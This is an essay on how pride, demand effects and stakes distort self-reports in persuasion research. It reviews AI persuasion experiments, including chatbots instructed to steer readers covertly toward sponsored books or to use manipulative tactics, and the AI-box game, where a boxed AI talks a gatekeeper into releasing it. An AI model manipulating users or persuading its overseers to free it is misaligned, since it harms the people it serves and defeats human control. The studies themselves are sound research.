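Self-regard can change the opinion a person reports before they hear any argument. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) combined experiments in which researchers warned people that they were about to receive a message opposing their views. They analyzed opinions measured between the warning and the message separately from opinions measured after the message.

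People who had been warned were harder to persuade once they had received the message. An earlier review of 12 studies had found the same, with a modest average correlation of 0.18. Before the message arrived, warned people defended their position if the topic had immediate consequences for them, but moved toward the position they were about to hear if it mattered less.

The psychologists McGuire and Millman suggested in 1965 that people give in to an argument before hearing it to avoid feeling gullible. Suppose a listener's agreement is 30 out of 100 and they expect a skilled speaker to raise it to 50. If they move to 45 before the speech, the speaker can take credit for only 5 points, and the other 15 look like the listener's own idea. McGuire and Millman expected this mainly on matters of preference, because people who change their minds about a fact can tell themselves that they followed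 the evidence.

Cialdini and colleagues argued instead that people retreat to the middle of the scale because a moderate position looks reasonable to whoever they are about to meet. The two explanations are hard to separate when the message opposes the person's view, because moving to the middle also moves the person toward the message. To separate them, Wood and Quinn compared warnings that revealed the speaker's position with warnings that revealed only the topic, since people who know only the topic can retreat to the middle but can't agree with the speaker in advance. They concluded that people were presumably protecting themselves from feeling gullible.

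In the experiments by Cialdini and colleagues, these early shifts in opinion disappeared when the researchers canceled the message. The shifts therefore look more like a way of managing an awkward situation than a real change of belief.

In an AI persuasion study, the effect of an early shift depends on when participants give their first rating. If they already know that an AI will try to persuade them, the first rating already includes the shift, and the study understates the total change. If they find out afterwards, the study counts the shift as persuasion even though it happened before the AI wrote anything. Researchers could measure the shift by asking for a rating both before and after the announcement, but the extra rating would give participants another answer to stay consistent with.

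### Conceding to a machine

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another participant on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and assigned sides at random. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the ten-minute debate, then guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

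Each participant was therefore a contestant as well as a judge, and reporting more agreement with the opponent meant conceding something in a debate they had just tried to win. On average, they did not report more agreement. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier working paper covering 820 participants, reported that people who debated a human finished 0.22 points further from their opponent's side. The researchers suspect that participants persuaded themselves by making their own case first, but an unwillingness to concede would produce the same result.

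In the 2025 paper, people who thought they had debated an AI had 37 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who thought they had debated a human. Salvi and colleagues suggest that losing may be easier to accept when there is no person on the other side. They stress that the finding is only a correlation, and the uncertainty range for the increase is wide, from 3 to 83 percent.

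GPT-4's better arguments could explain part of the association. GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent, at least when it had personal details about the participant. About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI, but 48 percent of those who debated a human also guessed AI. So about half of the people who believed they had faced an AI had actually faced one, compared with about a quarter of those who believed they had faced a human. Given the paper's estimates of how persuasive each kind of opponent was, this difference alone would raise the odds by roughly 13 percent, about a third of the reported association.

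Good arguments may also have made people suspect an AI, whoever wrote them. Or the guess may have been an excuse, since people who have just reported changing their minds may like to think that only a machine could have persuaded them. Pride would then distort their guess about the opponent but not the measure of persuasion.

Even if conceding to a machine is less embarrassing, that explains little of the AI's advantage in this experiment. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, the odds of greater agreement were 81 percent higher than in debates between humans. After the researchers adjusted for whether people believed their opponent was a human or an AI, the odds were still 70 percent higher.

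Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, provide a cleaner comparison. In one of their experiments, people discussed factual and reasoning questions with an adviser who was either another participant or GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and the researchers didn't reveal which. Among people with a human adviser, 53 percent thought it was an AI and the rest didn't. On the last question, the adviser won over 51 percent of one group and 47 percent of the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of these advisers were human, so GPT-5's stronger arguments can't affect the comparison. But the comparison involved only about 120 people, too few to rule out a difference of 15 points. Accepting help with a physics question may also hurt less than losing a debate.

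Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders favor a simpler explanation, that AI fits more argument into a conversation. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, about 55 words per message, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, almost exactly its lead over coached elite debaters. But long, fast messages also make an AI easier to recognize. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as people's, and 94 percent of participants recognized it. Limiting the AI's speed and length may therefore have made it both less informative and more embarrassing to agree with. To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary what people believe about the source while keeping the messages the same, as studies of AI source labels do.

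### Warned about the AI

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans rated their political attitudes, saw the warning or didn't, talked with a model that tried to change their minds, and rated their attitudes again. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 48 percent but didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI.

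The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than the measured one. The model argued against the initial position of everyone who had a clear one, and people with strong initial ratings often give milder ones the second time even without a conversation. Suppose people move 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, and 2 points of each change would have happened without any conversation. The measured change falls by half, but persuasion falls by two thirds, from 6 points to 2.

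It is less clear what the warning changed, because several different responses to it would lower the measured effect. People who expect selective evidence may examine it more carefully and end up less convinced. But a warning about manipulation also makes a change of mind more embarrassing, because anyone who reports one seems to have been manipulated despite the warning. Some people may therefore have been convinced and not said so. Others may have guessed that the researchers hoped the warning would work and answered accordingly.

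In the second experiment, some participants also learned which position the model would defend. This would have helped anyone who wanted to prepare counterarguments or to agree in advance. Their attitude change fell by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for people who saw only the general warning, so there is no sign that knowing the position mattered. This fits the finding that warnings produce resistance once people have received the message. It is weak evidence about preparation, though, because the model's position would have become obvious early in the conversation.

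The first experiment included a measure that could help distinguish disbelief from embarrassment. Participants chose which of two nonprofits with opposing priorities on housing should receive $100. Orchinik and Rand averaged this choice with four attitude ratings. If the warning affected the ratings much more than the donations, that would suggest that some people were hiding a change of mind, since people would be reluctant to send money to a cause they no longer favored just to look firm.

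### Steered toward a book

Researchers can sometimes observe a choice instead of relying on reported opinions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a conversation with one of five language models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalog as sponsored, without telling most participants.

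| Shopping condition | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

When the model openly tried to persuade people, only 22.3 percent said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. Compared with a chat that only showed sponsored books first, persuasion moved at least 34 in every 100 people to a sponsored book. Even if everyone who reported bias was among those 34, at least 12 changed their choice without reporting any.

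Embarrassment probably isn't the main reason these people didn't report the steering, though some may have noticed it and preferred not to admit it, especially if they had followed the recommendation. When the model tried to hide its intentions, only 14.6 percent reported bias, which makes sense if people were reporting what they noticed. Pride alone wouldn't make people less willing to admit steering when it was subtler, especially since fewer of them had chosen a sponsored book and so had that choice to be embarrassed about.

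The result for the group that saw the warning and labels is harder to explain. Each person's score was the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The average was only 35 percent, although the labels were on the screen throughout. Salvi and colleagues think people may not have connected a sponsored label with bias in the model. Comparing reports from people who chose a sponsored book with reports from people who didn't would help show whether embarrassment affected the scores, because only those who chose one had anything to be embarrassed about.

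The researchers also let participants exchange their book for a dollar, and offered the exchange again after explaining the experiment. After the explanation, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had faced persuasion. The drop was just as large among people who had already seen labels marking the sponsored books. They may have ignored the labels, or they may have disliked the book more after being told that an AI had talked them into it. Most people who had kept their book still kept it, either because they wanted to read it or because giving it up would have meant admitting a mistake.

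### What a judge's own account is worth

If people knew how persuadable they were, researchers could ask them and adjust the results. Jones and colleagues gave participants in three of their experiments a standard questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the AI's answer. That is a difference of only about 8 points between someone who scored higher than about 84 percent of people and someone who scored equally far below average.

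Even this weak relationship came mostly from questionnaire items about whether people enjoy thinking hard, which don't measure how easily they are persuaded. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so some may have rated themselves as more susceptible because the AI had just persuaded them. How much people thought they knew about physics, logic and probability predicted how many questions they got right, but not how well they resisted the AI.

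People's opinions of the adviser were a poor guide to their behavior too. In the first experiment, some participants had an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and the researchers told them the correct answer each time. On a fifth question, 61 percent still adopted its answer. Afterwards, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7. The comparison is a little unfair, because by then they had also seen the correct answer to the fifth question. But a researcher with only the ratings would conclude that hardly anyone had listened to the adviser.

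These results mainly cast doubt on answers to questions about influence, such as "Did the AI persuade you?" They matter less when participants rate the issue itself before and after a conversation and researchers compare them with a control group, because participants can give those ratings without knowing, or admitting, what moved them. Pride can still distort the second rating, particularly if people remember the first and want to look consistent. Researchers can avoid that by asking some participants only once, at the end, and comparing them with a control group that also answers once. This takes more participants, because researchers can no longer adjust for each person's initial rating.

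A judge's own account is most useful when it goes against the judge's self-image. Someone who argues against an opponent for ten minutes and then says the opponent persuaded them probably means it, because that is embarrassing to admit. The same statement is weaker evidence from someone who wants to seem open-minded. People who say that an AI had no effect on them may be right, but they would probably say much the same if it had.

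## Judges who guess what the experimenter hopes to find

People can report less persuasion than they felt out of pride, or more because they want to help the researchers. Suppose a participant rates their support for rent control, spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for it, and then sees the same question again. They can easily guess that the researchers want to know whether the chatbot changed their mind, and they may suspect that a change would make a better study. If they want the study to go well, they might raise their rating a few points.

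Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter hopes to find. They include rumors about the study, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure. A demand effect is a change in participants' answers caused by these cues. Orne thought that volunteers have a stake in an experiment's success because they want to feel they have contributed to science. After a session, they often asked whether they had ruined the experiment.

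### Push-ups and a panic button

Orne's team asked acquaintances for a favor and asked other people to take part in a short experiment. After they agreed, the team told both groups to do five push-ups. The acquaintances typically asked "Why?", while the people in the experiment typically asked "Where?"

The team also looked for a task so tedious that people would refuse to continue. They gave each volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each with 224 additions to do, took away the volunteer's watch and promised to come back eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In a later version, cards told volunteers to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. The volunteers still kept going for hours, and explained afterwards that they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.

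These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, and they show only that volunteers will obey, not that they will help confirm a hypothesis. An experiment by Orne and Karl Scheibe is better evidence. Other researchers had reported that people behave differently after hours without normal sights and sounds. Orne and Scheibe hardly deprived their volunteers of these, keeping them for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button. The ten people in the control group had no button, and the researchers told them they were controls.

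The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures. Only six of these differences were significant even by a lenient test, but the overall difference was unlikely to be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.001). People had apparently inferred from the button that something unpleasant ought to happen to them.

### Noticing, wanting and adjusting

A demand effect depends on what participants know about the hypothesis, whether they want to help, and how they go about helping, three factors that Corneille and Lush distinguish in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*.

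Participants may guess the hypothesis correctly, guess wrongly or have no idea. They may also want to help the researchers or to resist them. A participant who guesses wrongly and resists can still give the answer the researchers hope for. For example, someone who wrongly thinks the study aims to show that people ignore chatbots, and who wants to spoil it, will report agreeing with the chatbot.

People who want to help the experimenter can fake an answer, imagine themselves into the expected state, or produce that state without realizing it. Corneille and Lush describe an experiment in which people tasted distilled water and had to say whether it contained salt. About 30 percent later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

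A demand effect therefore doesn't have to be a lie. It differs from persuasion in its cause. A participant who moves from 40 to 55 because the chatbot made a good point has been persuaded, while one who moves because they think the researchers are hoping for it is showing a demand effect. Persuasion is the change that would remain if the same person had the same conversation while believing that the researchers didn't care how it turned out.

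Participants who want to help the researchers also need to know which way to adjust their answers, and in many surveys they don't. Suppose researchers expect people to be more willing to allow a rally if a news article about it mentions free speech. To help, someone who reads the version that doesn't mention free speech would have to report less support, but they don't know that another version exists. Helping is much easier in an AI persuasion study, because participants only have to move their answers toward whatever the AI argued for.

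Asking participants afterwards what they guessed about the experiment's purpose doesn't work well. They know that guessing it might disqualify their answers, and researchers don't want to lose data, so both have a reason to avoid the question. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance." Corneille and Lush cite a 2008 experiment by Nichols and Maner in which participants heard the hypothesis at the start, but none admitted knowing it when interviewed afterwards.

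Orne's alternative was to describe the whole procedure to people who hadn't taken part and ask how they would have answered. If their imagined answers match the real ones, participants' guesses about what the experimenter hoped to find could explain the result. In AI persuasion experiments, a match would be ambiguous, because people might correctly predict that a good argument would persuade them.

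### Telling participants the hypothesis

If people distort their answers to please researchers, telling them the hypothesis should increase the distortion. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this in five online surveys with more than 12,000 participants. They repeated five political science experiments, including the one about free speech and the rally, with a white supremacist group planning the rally. Before each experiment, some participants, chosen at random, read a hint about the hypothesis or an explicit statement of it. In one survey, some read a prediction of the opposite effect.

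Knowing the hypothesis didn't make people confirm it. Even a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis had inconsistent effects. One experiment tested whether Americans are less willing to attack a country developing nuclear weapons if it is a democracy. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect of democracy by 14 percentage points. In an experiment on welfare, the bonus increased the effect by about 5 points, which was borderline significant. Among people recruited through Qualtrics, a survey company, the bonus made no detectable difference in any experiment.

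One explanation is that people weren't paying attention. When participants had no information about the hypothesis, a third of them picked it correctly from a list. In an experiment about partisan news, stating the hypothesis outright raised the share who picked it by only 19 percentage points. If only those additional 19 people in every 100 changed their behavior, and each exaggerated the effect by 10 points, the average effect would rise by 1.9 points, which would probably be too small to detect in a survey of 1,395 people.

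A blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), reports the survey researcher Sood's argument that Mummolo and Peterson found so little sign of demand effects entirely because participants were inattentive. If so, their result is less reassuring for AI persuasion studies. A participant can click through a survey without reading it, but the conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants had to keep writing replies.

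Mummolo and Peterson also estimated how large the bias might be when nobody reveals the hypothesis. People who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment showed an effect about 6 points larger in the next, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If demand effects caused the whole difference, they would raise a typical average effect from 18 points to about 21. An increase of about 3 points matters little for an effect of 18, but it could account for most of an effect of 4.

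### Asking for a favor

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, compared mild and strong signals in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. The participants did one of 11 standard tasks, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. The weak signal told them that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would. Other participants read that the researchers expected less. The strong signal began "You will do us a favor if" and then asked for more or less.

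With weak signals, the "more" and "less" groups ended up 0.13 standard deviations apart on average, and in most tasks the difference wasn't statistically significant. With strong signals, they ended up about 0.6 standard deviations apart, and the difference was significant in every task, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06.

De Quidt and colleagues also had some people do a task twice, with a strong signal of what the researchers wanted only the second time. About 65 percent moved in the direction of the request, 30 percent didn't change, and 5 percent moved in the opposite direction. So most people will help researchers who ask them directly, if they know how to help.

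Cues about the experimenter's hypothesis have a small average effect on participants' answers, but the effect varies widely between studies. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, by Coles and colleagues, combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants such cues. On average, the cues moved answers 0.21 standard deviations toward the hypothesis, but a new result would probably fall between 0.46 standard deviations against it and 0.89 in its favor. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis. A researcher therefore can't correct for the cues by subtracting 0.21, because in some studies that would increase the error.

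More recent experiments have mostly found little effect of experimenter demand. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could manufacture a result by giving strong, opposite signals to the two groups in a comparison. They tried this on four well-known behavioral effects, in a laboratory and on two online platforms, and found no evidence that the signals could erase or reverse any of them. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis. This changed those participants' beliefs about the study's purpose but not their behavior or attitudes. One of the three experiments tried to change attitudes toward a group, which makes it unusually relevant to AI persuasion.

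de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the potential impact of demand is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

Most of these findings are compatible. People respond weakly when they learn what researchers expect, and more strongly when they are asked or paid to help, provided they notice and know what to do. The exception is that Winichakul and colleagues found a limited response to strong signals, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 0.6 standard deviations.

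However, all these experiments measure only the effect of an extra signal. If participants have already guessed what the researchers want, telling them again may change nothing, even if their answers were distorted from the start. This was less of a problem for Mummolo and Peterson, because only a third of their participants guessed the hypothesis unaided. The share is probably much higher in a study that asks participants about rent control, has a chatbot argue for it, and then asks the same question again. An informative test of such a study has to push participants away from their guess as well as toward it.

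### Finding the limits

De Quidt and colleagues designed their signals to push one group's answers up and another's down. Researchers can't observe what people would have answered without any wish to please, but they can look for that answer between the two groups.

For an AI persuasion study, the method would work as follows. Researchers randomly assign people to a neutral chat or a persuasive one, as usual. Just before the final rating, they tell some people in each group that they expect higher agreement than normal from those who see this message, and tell others that they expect lower agreement. The rest see no message. Suppose the average ratings, out of 100, come out like this:

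| | "We expect lower" | No message | "We expect higher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| Persuasive chat | 56 | 58 | 60 |

Without any message, the persuasive effect is 58 − 51, or 7 points. Based on the messages, the true average is between 50 and 52 after a neutral chat and between 56 and 60 after a persuasive one.

We get the smallest effect consistent with these limits by assuming that demand raised the persuasive group's ratings and lowered the neutral group's as much as possible. That effect is 56 − 52, or 4 points. Reversing both assumptions gives the largest effect, which is 60 − 50, or 10 points. The true effect is therefore between 4 and 10 points, plus the usual uncertainty from sampling, so demand can't explain the whole difference between the groups.

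When both groups read the same message, the effect is 8 points if the message says the researchers expect higher ratings and 6 if it says the opposite. If the messages are convincing enough to replace people's own guesses, both groups have the same idea of what the researchers want, and most of the demand effect cancels out. The average, 7 points, is then a reasonable single estimate.

The limits depend on two assumptions. The first is that people move, on average, in the direction of the message. Few people did the opposite in the repeated tasks, which supports this assumption. The second is that the message is at least as convincing as the cues that were already there. Suppose the chatbot persuaded nearly nobody, and the true average after a persuasive chat is 52, but people answer 58 because they think the researchers want agreement. A mild message might lower their answers only to 56.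 The limits would still be 4 and 10 points, which would exclude the true effect of about 1 point.

De Quidt and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let a participant's belief about the researchers' wishes run from −1, certain that they want low ratings, to 1, certain that they want high ones. The study's own cues have a strength c and the message has a strength m, both between 0 and 1. If the cues suggest high ratings and the message asks for low ones, the participant's belief becomes

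(c − m) / (1 − cm).

If c is 0.8 and m is 0.5, the result is 0.5. The participant still thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the researchers want high ratings, so the message hasn't reversed the participant's guess. If m is 0.9, the result is about −0.36, and the chance falls to 32 percent. The limits are valid only if m is at least c.

A stronger signal is safer but gives wider limits. In one of their experiments, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either for a cent per 100 points or for no pay. With weak signals, the effect of pay on effort was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With strong signals, it was between 0.23 and 1.21. Both ranges exclude zero, so pay made people work harder, but the size of the effect is very uncertain under strong signals.

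If people read the message before the conversation, it might change how they treat the AI's arguments, and therefore how much the AI persuades them. Showing it just before the final rating avoids this, but can't undo whatever people did during the conversation to talk themselves into the expected opinion.

### When the same question comes back

Orne used repeated measurement as his example of a procedure that reveals its purpose. If researchers give the same test before and after a treatment, he wrote, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected."

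Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss this worry, and recommended asking questions before and after a treatment whenever possible. A later paper, *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, objects that their conclusion rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey takers. By January 2025, other papers had cited their article 198 times, 88 of those times only to justify using the design.

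AI persuasion studies use several features that might limit demand effects. One is a control group that chats with the AI about a neutral topic. Comparing the two groups accounts for changes that come from answering twice or from spending time with a chatbot. It doesn't account for the wish to help the experimenter, because only the participants who heard the persuasive case can guess which way to move the slider. Orne's panic button experiment had the same problem, since only the volunteers given the button had a reason to expect an effect.

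Google DeepMind's researchers gave their control group more information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions about public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, had at least five exchanges with the model Gemini 3 Pro, and rated the belief again. The model had a hidden goal, and in one condition the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics. Control participants turned over information cards that favored one side.

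Because the cards also leaned one way, control participants could guess a direction too, and some of the demand effect should cancel out. But the cards may also persuade people, so the comparison measures how much more persuasive the AI is than one-sided cards. A chatbot that keeps arguing for one side probably also gives a clearer hint than a card does, so the demand effect is unlikely to cancel out completely.

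Comparisons between persuaders are more robust to demand effects. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved people about 13 points further than a neutral chat did, and demand could account for part of that. But AI also outperformed random laypeople by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters by 4.6. Participants in all of these groups heard arguments for a position and answered the same question twice. A general wish to help the researchers would raise every persuader's score, so it doesn't explain why the AI's was highest. Demand could explain the AI's lead only if people recognized the AI and guessed that the researchers wanted it to win.

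The same reasoning applies to the 2025 experiments with 19 language models. As Akbulut and colleagues summarize them, the factual richness of a model's replies affected persuasion more than personalization or the model's size did. People who only wanted to please the experimenter would have moved toward the model's side however many facts it offered.

### Later surveys and real money

Another safeguard is to ask participants again after a delay. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Some discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

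The effect lasted, which suggests that people weren't only being polite to a chatbot they had just talked to. But they may still have been guessing what the researchers hoped to find, because the same researchers asked the same question again. Anyone who remembered the conversation could guess the purpose again, and needed to remember only which way their rating had moved. A fading effect would have been ambiguous too, because people also forget good arguments.

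Asking some participants for their opinion only at the end guards against their wish to look consistent. It would help here too, although they may still remember what the AI argued for. Mummolo and Peterson mention that Druckman and Leeper did this in a study spread over several surveys because they worried that people would feel pressure to keep their answers stable.

Studies can also measure what people do. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to commit to an action in principle and then to back their views with money. In a final experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

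People are less likely to pretend to be persuaded when it costs them money. However, in the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, giving money away was among the tasks in which weak signals changed behavior most. People gave more real money when they read that the researchers expected them to. Donating in an online experiment closely resembles that task, so a donation doesn't prove that the argument moved the participant. The AI's lead over the canvassers is better evidence, since both were asking for donations to the same charity. Signing a petition on an outside website, as in the petition experiments, is also more trouble than most people would go to just to please a researcher.

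None of the main comparisons in these four projects varies what participants think the researchers want, so none measures demand directly. Results from other experiments give only a rough idea of what a direct test might find. If ratings on a 100-point attitude scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average response would be about 3 points to weak signals of what the researchers want and 15 points to strong ones. Suppose also that people in the persuasive and neutral chats responded equally, and as much to a request for low ratings as to one for high ratings. The limits around a 13-point effect would then be 10 and 16 points with weak signals, and −2 and 28 points with strong signals.

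Demand would therefore be a minor problem if asking the same question before and after a persuasive chat hints at the desired answer about as strongly as telling participants what the researchers expect. If the hint is closer in strength to asking participants for a favor, demand could explain the entire effect. Researchers could test whether some persuasion remains in the worst case by adding only two groups to an ordinary study. One would have a persuasive chat and then be asked to give low ratings, and the other would have a neutral chat and then be asked to give high ones.

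## Judges who decide their own question

A question is self-resolved when its official answer comes from someone with a stake in it. Suppose two people bet on whether an AI system will be able to draw a fox wearing lipstick by 2025. If the person who bet on "yes" also judges the drawing, the question is self-resolved. The question of whether ten minutes with a chatbot changed someone's mind about rent control is also self-resolved, because only that person can answer it.

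A stake can bias the verdict much more on the question about rent control, because nobody else can see what a judge thinks. Anyone can look at the fox, so a bettor who calls a bad drawing a success will hear objections, and can stretch the verdict only as far as the wording of the bet allows. The persuasion experiments described so far reduce this problem with control groups and thousands of participants, most of whom care little about the outcome. But some of the best-known tests of persuasion lack both, and their judges volunteered because they cared about the outcome.

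### The AI-box game

Some people who worry about powerful AI have proposed keeping it on a sealed computer that can communicate only by text. The usual objection is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk someone into letting it out. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed a game to people he was arguing with who couldn't imagine any words having that effect on them. He would play the AI, and the other person would play a gatekeeper who could release it. They would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper kept the AI in, Yudkowsky would pay them $10.

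The first two games had no agreed rules apart from the time limit and secrecy, and Yudkowsky wrote down the rest afterwards. The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by any means, including ignoring logic and stepping out of character. The gatekeeper has to let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing that the AI is released doesn't count. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that skeptics couldn't read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them.

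He won both games in 2002, the second for a stake of $20. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he described three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped.

Other people took up the game. Tuxedage, a pseudonymous player on the forum LessWrong, had won one game before he lost to two opponents who each paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 if he had won. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer describes playing against a housemate with no money at stake and releasing the AI after about four hours.

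| AI player | What the gatekeeper would lose by giving in | Gatekeepers who gave in |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's housemate | No money | 1 of 1 |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | $10 or $20 | 2 of 2 |
| Tuxedage, two games | $750 | 0 of 2 |
| Yudkowsky, later games | Thousands of dollars | 1 of 3 |

Money seems to make gatekeepers hard to persuade. The one person in the table who gave in despite a large stake thought so too. He said he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he was curious about the methods. He didn't think Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, whether money or status.

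If he is right, the game measures the gatekeeper's stake more than the AI player's persuasiveness. A gatekeeper who is $5,000 better off by refusing has a reason to refuse however good the argument is. One LessWrong reader concluded that a game without stakes is the most realistic, because the gatekeeper can then act on an argument that release would be best for the imaginary world. But a two-hour game doesn't reproduce the strong reasons a real gatekeeper would have to refuse, such as keeping their job and staying alive, or the reasons they might perhaps have to agree, such as the money a released AI could make.

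### Why the games settle so little

Eight games are too few to show that stakes matter. If four of the eight gatekeepers would have given in regardless of the money, all three low-stakes gatekeepers would be among those four by chance about one time in 14. If just one other gatekeeper won with little or no money at stake and never reported it, the chance of a pattern at least as strong rises to one in six.

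Such games probably exist. One commenter on the software engineer's post said that they had "predictably" won as gatekeeper and wondered how many others hadn't bothered to report it. Another remembered easily beating a friend around 2015. Wins may go unreported because two hours of saying no makes a less interesting story than a defeat.

Tuxedage's later results also weaken the pattern in the table. After his two losses, he had won one of four games as the AI, and he announced that he would charge $3,000 for future games and another $3,000 if he won. His record later reached three wins and three losses, so he won the next two. If those gatekeepers paid his new price, three of the seven gatekeepers with large stakes gave in, and the pattern mostly disappears.

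The high-stakes and low-stakes games also differed in who played and how. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine even a superhuman one persuading them. He made an exception for the people who offered thousands of dollars, who seemed to him merely curious. Tuxedage chose his opponents by the size of their bids and let one of them, Alexei, decide the facts of the imaginary world, which the AI player normally does. Alexei later said he would have lost under the original rules.

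The rules discourage gatekeepers from saying anything afterwards, so no one else can know why a gatekeeper gave in. Many players want the public to take AI risk seriously, and a gatekeeper's defeat is good publicity for that cause. A gatekeeper might release the AI partly for that reason, perhaps without quite admitting it.

Publishing the conversations would let outsiders look for such motives, although a log can't show what a gatekeeper was thinking. It would also create a new stake, because gatekeepers wouldn't want to be known for having been persuaded. The software engineer kept the conversation private because it was personal, and thought it would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. A reader suggested letting a trusted third party read the log and report only a few facts, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe. Tuxedage similarly had Alexei read the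 log of his other lost game and confirm that the players had followed the rules.

The gatekeepers' own assessments are no easier to interpret. Before playing, Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2 percent chance of beating him. Afterwards he gave Tuxedage an 80 percent chance of beating an average person, and the other winning gatekeeper said 90 percent. These later estimates may be accurate, but both gatekeepers had just paid $300 to play, and a stronger opponent made their victories more impressive. Tuxedage wondered whether they were rationalizing the purchase.

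Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence," which seems right. If the players reported honestly, the games show that a person who can't imagine being persuaded can still be persuaded. They don't measure how often people would release a real AI.

### Rewarding the right kind of stubbornness

A gatekeeper can win by typing "no" every few minutes, so the game rewards stubbornness at least as much as good judgment. One LessWrong reader who made this objection proposed fixing the problem by giving people a series of tests. Some tests would contain tricks meant to convince them of false conclusions, and others would contain good evidence for true ones. People would score points for accepting the true conclusions and resisting the false ones.

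With ten arguments of each sort, someone who rejects them all or accepts them all scores 10 out of 20. Only a person who can tell the arguments apart does better. This also leaves little reason to look tough, because toughness loses as many points as it gains.

Schoenegger and colleagues ran a quiz that comes close to this design. They paid people for correct answers, and Claude argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. By this standard, listening to Claude didn't improve people's judgment, since its arguments for wrong answers reduced the number of correct answers about as much as its arguments for right answers increased it.

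Fixing this requires questions with a correct answer, and "Should I let this AI out?" doesn't have one when a housemate is playing the AI. Someone also has to write good and bad arguments that the participants haven't already seen, which takes far more work than setting up a chat between two people.

### Deltas on ChangeMyView

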